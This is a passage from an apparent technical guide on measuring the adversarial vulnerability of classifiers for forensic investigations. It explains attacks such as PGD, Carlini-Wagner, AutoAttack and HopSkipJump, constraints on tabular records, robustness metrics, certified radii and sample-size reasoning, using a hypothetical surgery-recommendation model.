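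Testers often run PGD several times from random points within the budget, in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, so Mądry and colleagues inferred that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better than PGD.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can overestimate the robustness of some models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. They also found that the loss stops improving after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small. A report of 1,000 PGD steps therefore doesn't show that the test was strong.

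### DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation instead of filling a budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the fact that the shortest route to a linear classifier's boundary has an exact formula. For the L2 norm, the perturbation is

r = −(g(x) / ‖w‖²) × w

where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖ its Euclidean length. In the example ‖w‖² is 2.42, so r is about (−0.104, 0.069, −0.043, −0.026), with a length of 0.135. The L-infinity version of the formula gives the familiar 0.075.

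For a neural network, DeepFool goes through these steps:

1. It replaces the model with a linear approximation at the current point.
2. It computes the shortest move to the nearest boundary of that approximation.
3. It makes the move and checks the real model's decision.
4. If the decision hasn't changed, it repeats the process from the new point.

The last point often lies exactly on the boundary, so the original implementation enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method doesn't guarantee the true minimum. Its result is an upper limit on that minimum, so a smaller perturbation may exist. On two classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, DeepFool's perturbations were still more than ten times smaller on average than FGSM's.

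DeepFool is untargeted, so it can't aim for a chosen wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed a slower attack that can. Their L2 version searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second penalises the search as long as the model has not given the target answer t. If Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i,

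f(x′) = max(highest Zᵢ among the other classes − Zₜ, −κ)

The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds a good value by trial. In the four-value example, c = 0.1 makes the penalty too weak, and the search stops at a score of 0.089, where the classifier still labels the input as surgery. Any c above about 0.174 takes the search to the boundary, 0.135 away. Carlini and Wagner chose c with 20 rounds of binary search, running up to 10,000 optimisation steps per round. They also compared seven versions of f, and the worst needed perturbations about three times as large as the best.

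The setting κ (kappa) controls how far past the boundary the perturbed input must go. With κ = 0.1, the example's score has to fall to −0.1, and the smallest L2 perturbation grows from 0.135 to 0.199. An attacker may accept the larger perturbation so that the input is still misclassified after small disturbances or by another model. An input far inside the wrong class can therefore be an adversarial sample.

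Carlini and Wagner developed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image, so an investigator who had used only the earlier ones would have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a tester would not have to choose step sizes and similar settings for each model. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the inputs that the previous ones failed to break:

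1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. It begins with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of 100 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
2. APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
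3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, again for nine wrong classes. A result counts only if it fits the budget.
4. Square, a random search that doesn't use gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss deals with a numerical problem. If a model's scores are very far apart, its probability for the top class rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Gradient attacks then have no direction to follow. The basic DLR loss for an input of class y is

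DLR = −(Z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the full surgery classifier gives microsurgery a score of 3, radiosurgery 1 and observation −1, and microsurgery is correct, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5.

The four attacks can give very different results on the same model. On one defended image classifier, APGD with cross-entropy left 89% of the test images correctly classified, while APGD with the DLR loss left none. On another, FAB caused no misclassifications, but Square caused the classifier to misclassify most of the images.

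AutoAttack needs changes to work on the surgery classifier, because its targeted DLR loss uses the fourth-highest score and the classifier has only three classes. The basic DLR loss would work with three classes but not on the simplified two-class version, where the investigator can attack the raw score directly. In their standard AutoAttack tests, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude models that have mostly zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for every input. An investigator testing such a model needs attacks built for it.

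### Searching with scores or labels alone

Many services return a score or probability for each class but keep the weights private. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs only those scores. The L-infinity version first adds vertical stripes to the image, each shifting the colours up or down by the maximum allowed amount. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the colours of all its pixels to the maximum allowed distance above or below their original values. The attack keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search continues.

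Square always uses the full budget because successful L-infinity perturbations usually push almost every value to its limit. If each value in the four-value example is raised or lowered by ε = 0.1, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and two of them flip the decision. One is the FGSM result, and the other is the same except that it raises the growth index, which gives a score of −0.01. A tester can quickly try all 16, but an image has far too many combinations for that. Even so, when Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square on three undefended ImageNet models with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, successful attacks took an average of only 31, 73 and 197 queries.

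Patient records have no equivalent of squares of neighbouring pixels. A much simpler method is enough for a linear tabular model. If the interface returns the raw score, the investigator can find the four weights and the constant with five well-chosen queries, then do every calculation by hand.

Some interfaces return only the label. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, searches for the smallest perturbation under this restriction:

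1. It starts from any input that gets the wrong answer, such as the original image mixed with a lot of noise.
2. It moves towards the original by repeated halving until it is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. It applies about 100 tiny random changes at this point and records the label after each. Averaging the changes, with a plus sign for those labelled wrongly and a minus sign for the rest, gives an estimate of the gradient's direction.
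4. It steps in that direction, further into the wrong class, and returns to step 2. The number of random changes grows with each round.

Suppose the investigator of the simplified classifier starts from another patient, (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), whose score of −0.06 means observation. Halving the interval between the two patients ten times locates a boundary point to within a thousandth of the distance between them. That point is 0.365 from the original patient, almost three times the minimum distance of 0.135. The attack's later rounds reduce the distance to that minimum.

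Getting close to the smallest adversarial perturbation of a real image takes many queries. For an ImageNet model, Chen and colleagues report a median L2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. An investigator who stopped at 1,000 would have overestimated the necessary perturbation more than tenfold. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, the median was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Google's image service at the time allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 20,000 queries in about 11 minutes. A suspect who searched this way would probably have left many similar inputs in the log.

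### Transfer from a surrogate

An investigator who can send few or no queries to the target model can instead attack a surrogate, because the resulting sample may also fool the target. A hospital could train a surrogate on its logged patient records and the target's recommendations for them. The attack has full access to the surrogate's weights. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that it sends no queries to the target during the search. A single query afterward tests whether the sample also fools the target.

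Even when a surrogate is accurate, an attack computed on it can miss a perturbation that would change the real classifier's output. Suppose the hospital's surrogate has the correct sign for three weights but gives frailty a small positive weight instead of −0.8. FGSM on the surrogate then lowers frailty instead of raising it. The real classifier's score falls only from 0.21 to 0.09 and the recommendation remains surgery, even though another perturbation of the same size would change it.

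The choice of surrogate matters in experiments on image classifiers. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), one attack built on a group of surrogates succeeded on about 78% of inputs against two convolutional networks but only 30% and 34% against two transformers, which are a different type of network. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares ordinary surrogates with surrogates trained to resist attack. The ordinary ones did better by an average of 35 percentage points against an undefended model, but worse by about 6 points against resistant models. The investigator may not know whether the vendor's model is resistant, so it makes sense to try both kinds of surrogate.

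The surrogate's resistance to attack seems to matter less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models by their resistance to AutoAttack, took one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate, and found no consistent link between a surrogate's rank and how well its samples transferred.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using at least three surrogates, some similar to the model under test and some not. It measures similarity by centred kernel alignment, which compares the internal activity of two networks on the same inputs. This requires access to the model's internals, so the advice suits a vendor better than an outside investigator. Trying many surrogates also makes it easier to pick a favourable one, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns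 can by itself produce high success rates and make attacks seem more transferable than they are. An investigator should therefore report every surrogate tried.

A sample that fools the deployed model shows that the model is vulnerable, regardless of where the sample came from. If the vendor has deleted the model, a successful attack on a surrogate shows only that a similar model was vulnerable.

The table sets out what each attack needs and roughly how much work it takes for one input.

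| Attack | What the tester needs | Question | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients | Sample within the budget? | One gradient |
| PGD | Gradients | Sample within the budget? | Tens to hundreds of steps, often from several starts |
| DeepFool | Gradients | How small? | About a second or less in the original tests |
| Carlini-Wagner | Gradients | How small? | Up to 10,000 steps for each value of c |
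| AutoAttack | Gradients and scores | Sample within the budget? | 100 steps per gradient run, up to 5,000 queries |
| Square | Scores | Sample within the budget? | Tens to hundreds of queries if the model is undefended, up to 10,000 otherwise |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | How small? | 1,000 to 25,000 queries |
| Transfer | A surrogate's weights | Usually, sample within the budget? | No queries during the search, one to confirm |

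### Constraints on patient records and other tables

The FGSM attack on the patient lowered the age from 50 to 40. If the hospital takes ages from a national register, nobody filling in the form can change them. With age fixed, a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16, which leaves it at 0.05, and the recommendation is still surgery. There is no longer an adversarial sample within 0.1 for this patient, even though the model is the same.

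The smallest budget that works without changing the age is 0.138. The growth index is only 0.1 and can't go below zero, so it can contribute at most 0.03 of the 0.21 needed. Frailty and size have to provide the other 0.18, which takes a budget of 0.18/1.3 = 0.138. Dividing the full 0.21 by 1.6 gives 0.131, which is too small because it assumes the growth index can go below zero.

Running an ordinary attack and removing the forbidden changes afterwards can be a serious mistake, because this can miss an attack that uses only permitted changes. Suppose an L1 budget of 0.3 limits the total size of the changes. The smallest change that flips the decision lowers the age by slightly more than 0.175, because age has the largest weight. If the investigator then restores the true age, the input is back to its original values and the model seems safe. A search that keeps the age fixed from the start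 instead raises frailty by slightly more than 0.2625, which is within the budget and flips the decision.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured a similar effect on images in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limiting how much any single value could change. Enforcing the limit at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping the finished perturbation. Their projection gives each value its own upper and lower limit. An investigator can adapt it to tables by setting both limits to zero for any value that can't change.

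Other values depend on each other. Suppose the hospital's software always calculates the growth index as half the tumour size. The FGSM result has a size of 0.1 and a growth index of 0, which no real form could produce. Correcting the index to 0.05 gives a score of −0.055, so this attack still works. Other attacks may fail after such a correction, so the safest approach is to alter only the fields that a person can edit and to run the real preprocessing after every change.

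Rounding can also undo a result. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary puts the age at 42.5 years, but the form accepts only whole years. With the other changes in place, the classifier outputs surgery at age 43 and observation at 42. The investigator should therefore judge success on values that the form accepts. Carlini and Wagner faced the same problem with pixels, which have only 256 levels. They rounded each finished image and, where rounding had weakened the attack, restored it by changing one pixel at a time.

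No norm suits categorical fields well. Software often encodes family history as two values, one for "no family history" and one for "family history", and sets one to 1 and the other to 0. Switching the answer changes both values by 1, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 excludes a change that a clerk could make with one click. Limiting the number of edited fields is more realistic.

TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark, supplies datasets from finance, healthcare and security, with rules like these about which features can change and how they relate. The constrained adaptive attack, by some of the same researchers, first runs a version of PGD that respects the rules. Where that fails, it switches to a slower evolutionary search, which makes random variations and keeps the best. This search doesn't need gradients, which is generally useful for tabular data because many tabular classifiers are collections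 of decision trees, whose scores change in jumps and so have no useful gradient.

### Constraints on text and malware

Text can't be changed by a fraction of a word, so attacks on it make discrete edits and need some way to check that the meaning has survived. TextFooler, published in 2019, removes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score depends on it. It then tries synonyms for the most influential words, rejecting any that have the wrong part of speech or that make the sentence too different according to a separate language model. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

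These checks are approximate. In a medical note, "bulk" might pass as a synonym for "mass" but puzzle a doctor, and replacing "mild" with "moderate" could change the right treatment and so the true class. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the successful edits, ideally without knowing which text is the original.

TextAttack, a software library from 2020, builds each text attack from a goal, a set of permitted edits, a set of constraints and a search method. This makes it easier to match a test to a case. For example, an investigator who suspects deliberate misspellings can permit character changes and keep the same search method.

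Attacks on malware detectors must meet a stricter requirement because, as Carlini and Wagner note, the altered file has to remain malware. A detector usually works on features extracted from the file, and an algorithm can easily alter those features in ways that no working file could match. To count a success, the investigator needs a file that still does what the original did, which means running both on an isolated computer and comparing their behaviour. An attack that succeeds only on the extracted features may show a weakness in the classifier, but it doesn't show that anyone could have exploited it.

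### Matching the test to the suspect

An investigator normally needs two versions of the test. The first uses the strongest attacks that the available access allows, to find out whether the model is vulnerable. The second uses only attacks that a particular suspect could have carried out. A model may fail the first test even though a clerk whose only access was a web form couldn't have exploited the weakness.

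If a clerk sees only the final recommendation, can edit frailty and tumour size, and submitted 40 forms that month, the matching test uses only labels, changes only those two fields and stops after 40 queries. HopSkipJump would make little progress on an image in 40 queries, but even trial and error might succeed on two numbers. The clerk could also have had help from somebody with access to the model's weights, or have practised on a surrogate model. The number of logged queries limits which attacks the clerk could have used only if other evidence rules out both possibilities.

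The norm should reflect how the suspect could have changed the input. L-infinity suits a faint change across a whole picture. For a form, the number of altered fields is often the better measure. In the example, a clerk who alters only one field can flip the decision by changing age or frailty. Changing only tumour size or the growth index isn't enough, because even reducing them to zero lowers the score by only 0.10 and 0.03 respectively.

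The standard limits on perturbation size come from image research. For L-infinity tests, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 8/255 in small photographs and 4/255 in ImageNet images, which is meant to leave the true class unchanged. These limits have no medical meaning, so for a patient record, a surgeon should state how far each value could change without changing the right treatment.

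Suppose the surgeon allows no change in age, 0.05 in frailty, and 0.02 each in tumour size and growth. The score can then fall by at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.056. Since the score is 0.21, no permitted change can flip this patient's recommendation. This calculation is a proof because the classifier is linear; with a neural network, the investigator could only report that the attacks found no such change within the same limits.

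The test should also match the direction of the suspected error. If the suspicious recommendation was microsurgery, the investigator should start with similar patients who should have had observation and use a targeted attack to try to get microsurgery. PGD and Carlini-Wagner can do this, but DeepFool can't. The investigator should write down the attack, norm, limits and target before the first run. Otherwise they may keep adjusting them until something succeeds, and the result would then be weak evidence about the suspect.

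### Software and records

Most investigators will not need to program these attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the most convenient library for a case like the surgery classifier, because it works with tree-based and other tabular models as well as neural networks. Foolbox concentrates on neural networks. Both libraries include HopSkipJump and the main gradient attacks. AutoAttack is also available as its own package.

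Newer frameworks automate more of the process. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents one that includes over 50 attacks, tests several norms, reports the worst result and selects later attacks based on earlier results. It can also export its results in a standard format that other software can read. One independent researcher developed it, and its reported evaluation uses image classifiers trained on a single dataset. For evidence that may go to court, an older library with more users is easier to defend, but an investigator could also use the new framework to look for weaknesses that the older library missed.

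Different calculations can share the same attack name. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which describes another widely used library, prints the FGSM formula without the sign function. If that formula is applied literally to the example patient at ε = 0.1, with the usual loss for a two-class linear model, the score falls only to about 0.10 and the recommendation stays at surgery. The version with the sign function flips the recommendation, so two experts could both write "FGSM, epsilon 0.1" in their reports and reach opposite conclusions.

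To let somebody else repeat the test, the investigator should record:

- the hashes of the model and preprocessing code, and whether the attack altered the raw form or the preprocessed numbers
- the library, its version and any changes to its code
- the norm, the budget, the scale of each value, and all rules about which values can change
- the loss function, step size, number of steps, restarts and query limit
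- the target class, starting points and random seeds
- the training data and design of any surrogate
- every input tested, including those on which the attack failed

It also helps to save each successful altered input exactly as the system would receive it. Another examiner can then confirm the wrong answer by running the model once, even if finding the input took hours.

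## Measuring how vulnerable the model is

An attack on one input shows whether somebody could fool the model on that input. To measure how vulnerable the whole model is, an investigator has to attack many inputs and summarise the results. Investigators use several summary measures, which can rank the same two models differently.

### Two models and ten patients

Suppose a hospital compares two versions of the simplified surgery classifier on ten patients for whom surgeons agree on the right treatment. The table gives the smallest L-infinity perturbation that makes each model wrong. Assume these distances are exact, as they can be for a linear model.

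| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.04 | already wrong |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.07 | already wrong |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.11 | already wrong |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors within the budget. With a budget of 0.05, the attack on model A succeeds for patients 1, 2 and 3, so the rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The attack on model B succeeds only for patient 10. The three patients that B misclassifies even without an attack don't count, so its rate is 1 out of 7, or 14%.

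Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so B's three ordinary mistakes do count here. At the same budget, robust accuracy is 70% for A and 60% for B. The two measures have a simple relationship:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For B, this gives 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6.

Now suppose A's interface returns only labels while B's returns scores, so a typical successful attack takes 2,000 queries on A and 150 on B. The models then compare as follows.

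| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks less vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at 0.05 | 30% | 14% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.05 | 70% | 60% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 0.10 | 20% | 50% | B |
| Median smallest perturbation | 0.075 | 0.13 | B |
| Median number of queries | 2,000 | 150 | A |
| Smallest perturbation for patient 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 | A |

An investigator who suspects that someone altered a record needs the attack success rate, because they suspect the model would have classified the original correctly. Robust accuracy is more useful to a hospital choosing between models, because it also counts ordinary mistakes, which harm patients too.

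Robustness figures with different denominators are not directly comparable. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the share of correctly classified inputs that stayed correct under attack with the share of all inputs that a mathematical guarantee covered. The first was up to 30 percentage points higher. As the paper acknowledges, the classifier's ordinary mistakes also lower the second figure, so the gap exaggerates how conservative the guarantee was.

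### Curves, medians and queries

Two models can have similar robust accuracy at one perturbation budget and differ at others. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ways of training the same small image network to resist attack. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, two of the resulting networks had robust accuracies of 23.8% and 22.7%. At 32/255, the first had 4.1% and the second had zero. If an investigator doesn't know how large the suspected perturbation was, robust accuracy across a range of budgets is more useful than robust accuracy at any one.

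Reporting the median smallest perturbation avoids having to choose a budget. A change of that size is enough to make the model misclassify half of the inputs it originally classified correctly. The median is a poor guide to the most vulnerable inputs, however. Model B has a median of 0.13, but a change of 0.03 is enough to make it misclassify patient 10. For a neural network, attacks give only an upper limit on each input's smallest perturbation, so the median is an upper limit too.

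The number of queries measures how much effort an attack takes when the attacker has access only to the model's interface. The number is always specific to a particular attack and usually to a query limit. If the attack fails on half of the inputs within 10,000 queries, the median query count for successful attacks alone makes the model look easier to attack than it is. The investigator should therefore also report how often the attack succeeded within the limit.

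### Certified radius

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size, called the certified radius, changes the model's decision on a given input. The model's true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy proven by certificates and the accuracy measured under attack, because a proof can fail on a robust input and an attack can miss an adversarial sample. For one small image network on the public leaderboard RobustBench, these figures are 32.24% and 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The gap is usually much wider for large networks.

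One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the model's score can change. If the score g(x) changes by at most K for every unit of L2 distance, no perturbation smaller than |g(x)|/K can bring it to zero. For the linear surgery classifier, K is the L2 norm of its weights, √2.42 = 1.556. The example patient's score of 0.21 gives a certified radius of 0.21/1.556 = 0.135, which equals the distance to the boundary from DeepFool's formula.

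For a deep network, a simple upper bound on K is the product of the bounds for its layers. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network's output never changes nearly that fast, and the certified radius becomes too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Its best ImageNet network classified 57.0% of images correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a certified L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 classified 22.4% correctly with that radius certified.

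These radii are small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 norm of 0.14 allows every colour value to change by about 0.0004, a tenth of one brightness level. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 6.

Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, the certified L2 radius is

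R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Because p comes from a sample, the calculation uses a cautious lower estimate of it, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. Standard smoothing took them about 14 seconds per image on one graphics card.

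Which σ gives the higher certified accuracy can depend on the radius. Sun and colleagues tested the same classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 57.0% with σ = 0.25 and 49.5% with σ = 0.5. At 0.75, it was 35.3% with σ = 0.25 and 38.2% with σ = 0.5. At 1.0, it was zero with σ = 0.25, because even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of only about 0.8 at that noise level.

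A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network. If the hospital's classifier processed each record once, without added noise, an investigator can't use smoothing afterwards to prove that its decision was stable. A certificate based on K does apply to the deployed model, if someone can compute a useful K for it.

### Probabilistic robustness

Attacks and certificates concern the worst possible perturbation. Probabilistic robustness concerns random ones, and is therefore the better measure of whether an accident could have changed a decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for one input as the probability that the model still gives the right answer after a random perturbation of limited size:

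PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y

Here f is the classifier, y is the true class, γ is the size limit and δ comes from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise. An investigator can estimate this probability by adding noise from that distribution to the input a few thousand times and calculating the fraction of answers that are correct.

A model's accuracy can be much higher under random noise than under attack. In PRBench, an ordinary network for CIFAR-10 classified 94.85% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.03 to images the network had classified correctly, it was still right 97.64% of the time. With noise of up to 0.12, this fell to 47.07%.

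The two measures can also rank models differently. Among the seven networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on adversarial samples, the one with the highest probabilistic robustness at 0.03 (99.68%) had the lowest robust accuracy under AutoAttack (44.01%). All seven scored above 99% on noise, so the differences between them matter much less there than under attack.

An average of 97.64% could result from every image failing occasionally or from a few images failing nearly always. PRBench therefore also reports the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under at least 99% of random perturbations. For the ordinary network this share was 89.82%, so about one in ten correctly classified images failed under more than 1% of the perturbations. If the disputed input is one of these, a sensor fault or a rounding error becomes a more plausible explanation.

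### The whole model and the one disputed input

The measures so far mostly describe a model's behaviour over many inputs, but the investigation concerns a single input. Model B is less vulnerable than A by most of the measures in the example. If the dispute is about patient 10, however, B is more vulnerable, because a change of 0.03 is enough to fool it, compared with 0.12 for A. An attack success rate of 14% doesn't mean that the attack has a 14% chance of working on this patient.

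The investigator should therefore also measure how far the logged input is from the nearest input for which the classifier gives the right answer. The earlier example patient, with a score of 0.21, was 0.075 from the boundary in the L-infinity norm. If surgeons decide that observation was the right treatment, any original record that the classifier would have labelled "observation" must differ from the logged one by at least 0.075 in some value, which is seven and a half years on the age scale. The investigator can then rule out a tiny perturbation as the cause of this decision, however vulnerable the model is in general.

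This argument needs an exact distance or a certificate, because an attack on a neural network can miss a closer neighbour.

The distance is also hard to interpret without results for other inputs. If the disputed record is 0.02 from the boundary, that is normal when 95% of comparable records are at least as close, but unusual when only 2% are. Even then, an unaltered borderline record would be just as close. The investigator therefore needs the model-wide results for comparison, as well as the individual distance to see how small a change could have moved this record across the boundary.

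### How many inputs to test

If an attack fails on all 100 inputs in a random sample, its true success rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 independent failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03. The investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. The limit is about 10% after 30 failures out of 30, and about 1% after 300 out of 300.

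Estimates from small samples are just as uncertain when some attacks succeed. For the 3 successes out of 10 on model A, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65%. For the 1 success out of 7 on model B, it is 0.4% to 58%. Ten patients are enough to explain the measures, but far too few to show which model is more vulnerable. With 30 successes out of 100, the interval would narrow to 21% to 40%.

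These calculations assume independent trials. Ten attacks from different starting points on one patient's record count as one trial, and ten almost identical records from the same patient count as little more than one. The ranges also account only for sampling error in this particular attack's success rate, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

Sampling error also affects published rankings. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack results on 1,000 images for four ImageNet models built or trained to resist adversarial samples. Robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the top model's 2.2-point lead over the next is not, by itself, clear evidence that it is more robust.

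### Which inputs and which comparison model

The test inputs should resemble the disputed one. For example, an attack might succeed on 100 of 1,000 patients (10%), including 30 of the 50 who are over 80 and have small tumours (60%) and 70 of the other 950 (about 7%). If the disputed input is from an 84-year-old with a small tumour, the relevant figure is 60%, and the overall rate would badly understate how exposed such a patient is.

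For the surgery classifier, the investigator could choose patients from the same clinic and the same months as the disputed patient, with similar ages and diagnoses and the same correct treatment. The investigator should match patients on facts that the suspect couldn't have changed. If somebody may have altered the tumour size in the record, matching on the recorded size could select the wrong patients. The investigator should choose the inputs, like the attack settings, before running any attack.

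Running the same attack on a comparison model shows whether the result is unusual. If the attack succeeds on 96% of comparable patients with the hospital's classifier and on 95% with a plain model trained on the same data, the hospital's classifier is about as vulnerable as an ordinary one. If it succeeds on 20% with the February version and 96% with the March version, something about the model probably changed in between, and the investigator should find out what.

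The comparison should use the same inputs, attack, norm and budget, and a similar kind of model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison model can matter, although for ordinary accuracy rather than vulnerability. On CIFAR-10, defended models were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model of any kind, but only 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design.

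### Current values for image models

Undefended image models have almost no robust accuracy at the standard budgets. RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its accuracy is also 0.0% at RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5.

Defended models do much better. Bunzel compiled the results of 186 of them from RobustBench. The table gives his averages and, in the last column, the highest results from two newer approaches. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

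| Images and budget | Defended models | Mean robust accuracy | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 71.0% |

The three high results on CIFAR come from a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained large transformers on adversarial versions of real and computer-generated images. The ImageNet result comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024). They trained a model with a billion weights on about a billion images.

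Bunzel gives a slightly higher best figure for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, measured with AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 73.10% for the same model under a stronger attack, which puts it behind another model with 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% for a model using the same defence. Wu and colleagues tested their models with AutoAttack, so their figures could also fall under a stronger attack designed for those models.

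None of these values is a standard for patient records or text, so it is much better to compare the surgery classifier with a model trained on the same kind of records than with any image leaderboard.

### Testing several norms at once

A model that resists one kind of perturbation may still be vulnerable to another. If a tester counts an input as robust only when it survives every attack, testing another norm can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Suppose 70% of inputs survive an L-infinity attack and 70% survive an L2 attack. The share that survives both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

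In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included the three norms, shifts in colour, and small distortions that move pixels. For each attack, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained specifically to resist that attack, then multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 means the model was as accurate as the small network.

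The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Every model therefore kept no more than about 3% of the specialist's accuracy under at least one attack. Dai and colleagues conclude that all the models did worse than random guessing in the worst case. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked only fourth to sixth on average, so ranking the models by average score would not have identified them.

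Worst-case scores depend heavily on which attacks the tester includes. None of the 16 models had trained against all nine types, and 180 attacks give the tester many chances to find a weakness. An investigator who tries every norm could probably call any model vulnerable, which is another reason to match the test to the suspected attack.

High robust accuracy is also weak evidence of how a model handles inputs that aren't small changes to ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of defended models disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes the models suggested. When an image was designed to make a model disagree with another, the model's answer matched a person's choice only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice about 86% of the time.

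### What the word "vulnerable" can distinguish

Attacks succeed on at least one input for practically every undefended image classifier and also for the best defended ones, so calling a model vulnerable on that basis hardly distinguishes it from other deployed models. Wu and colleagues' strongest CIFAR-10 model classifies 95.76% of unaltered images correctly and 74.97% under AutoAttack, so the attack fools it on about 22% of the images it would otherwise get right.

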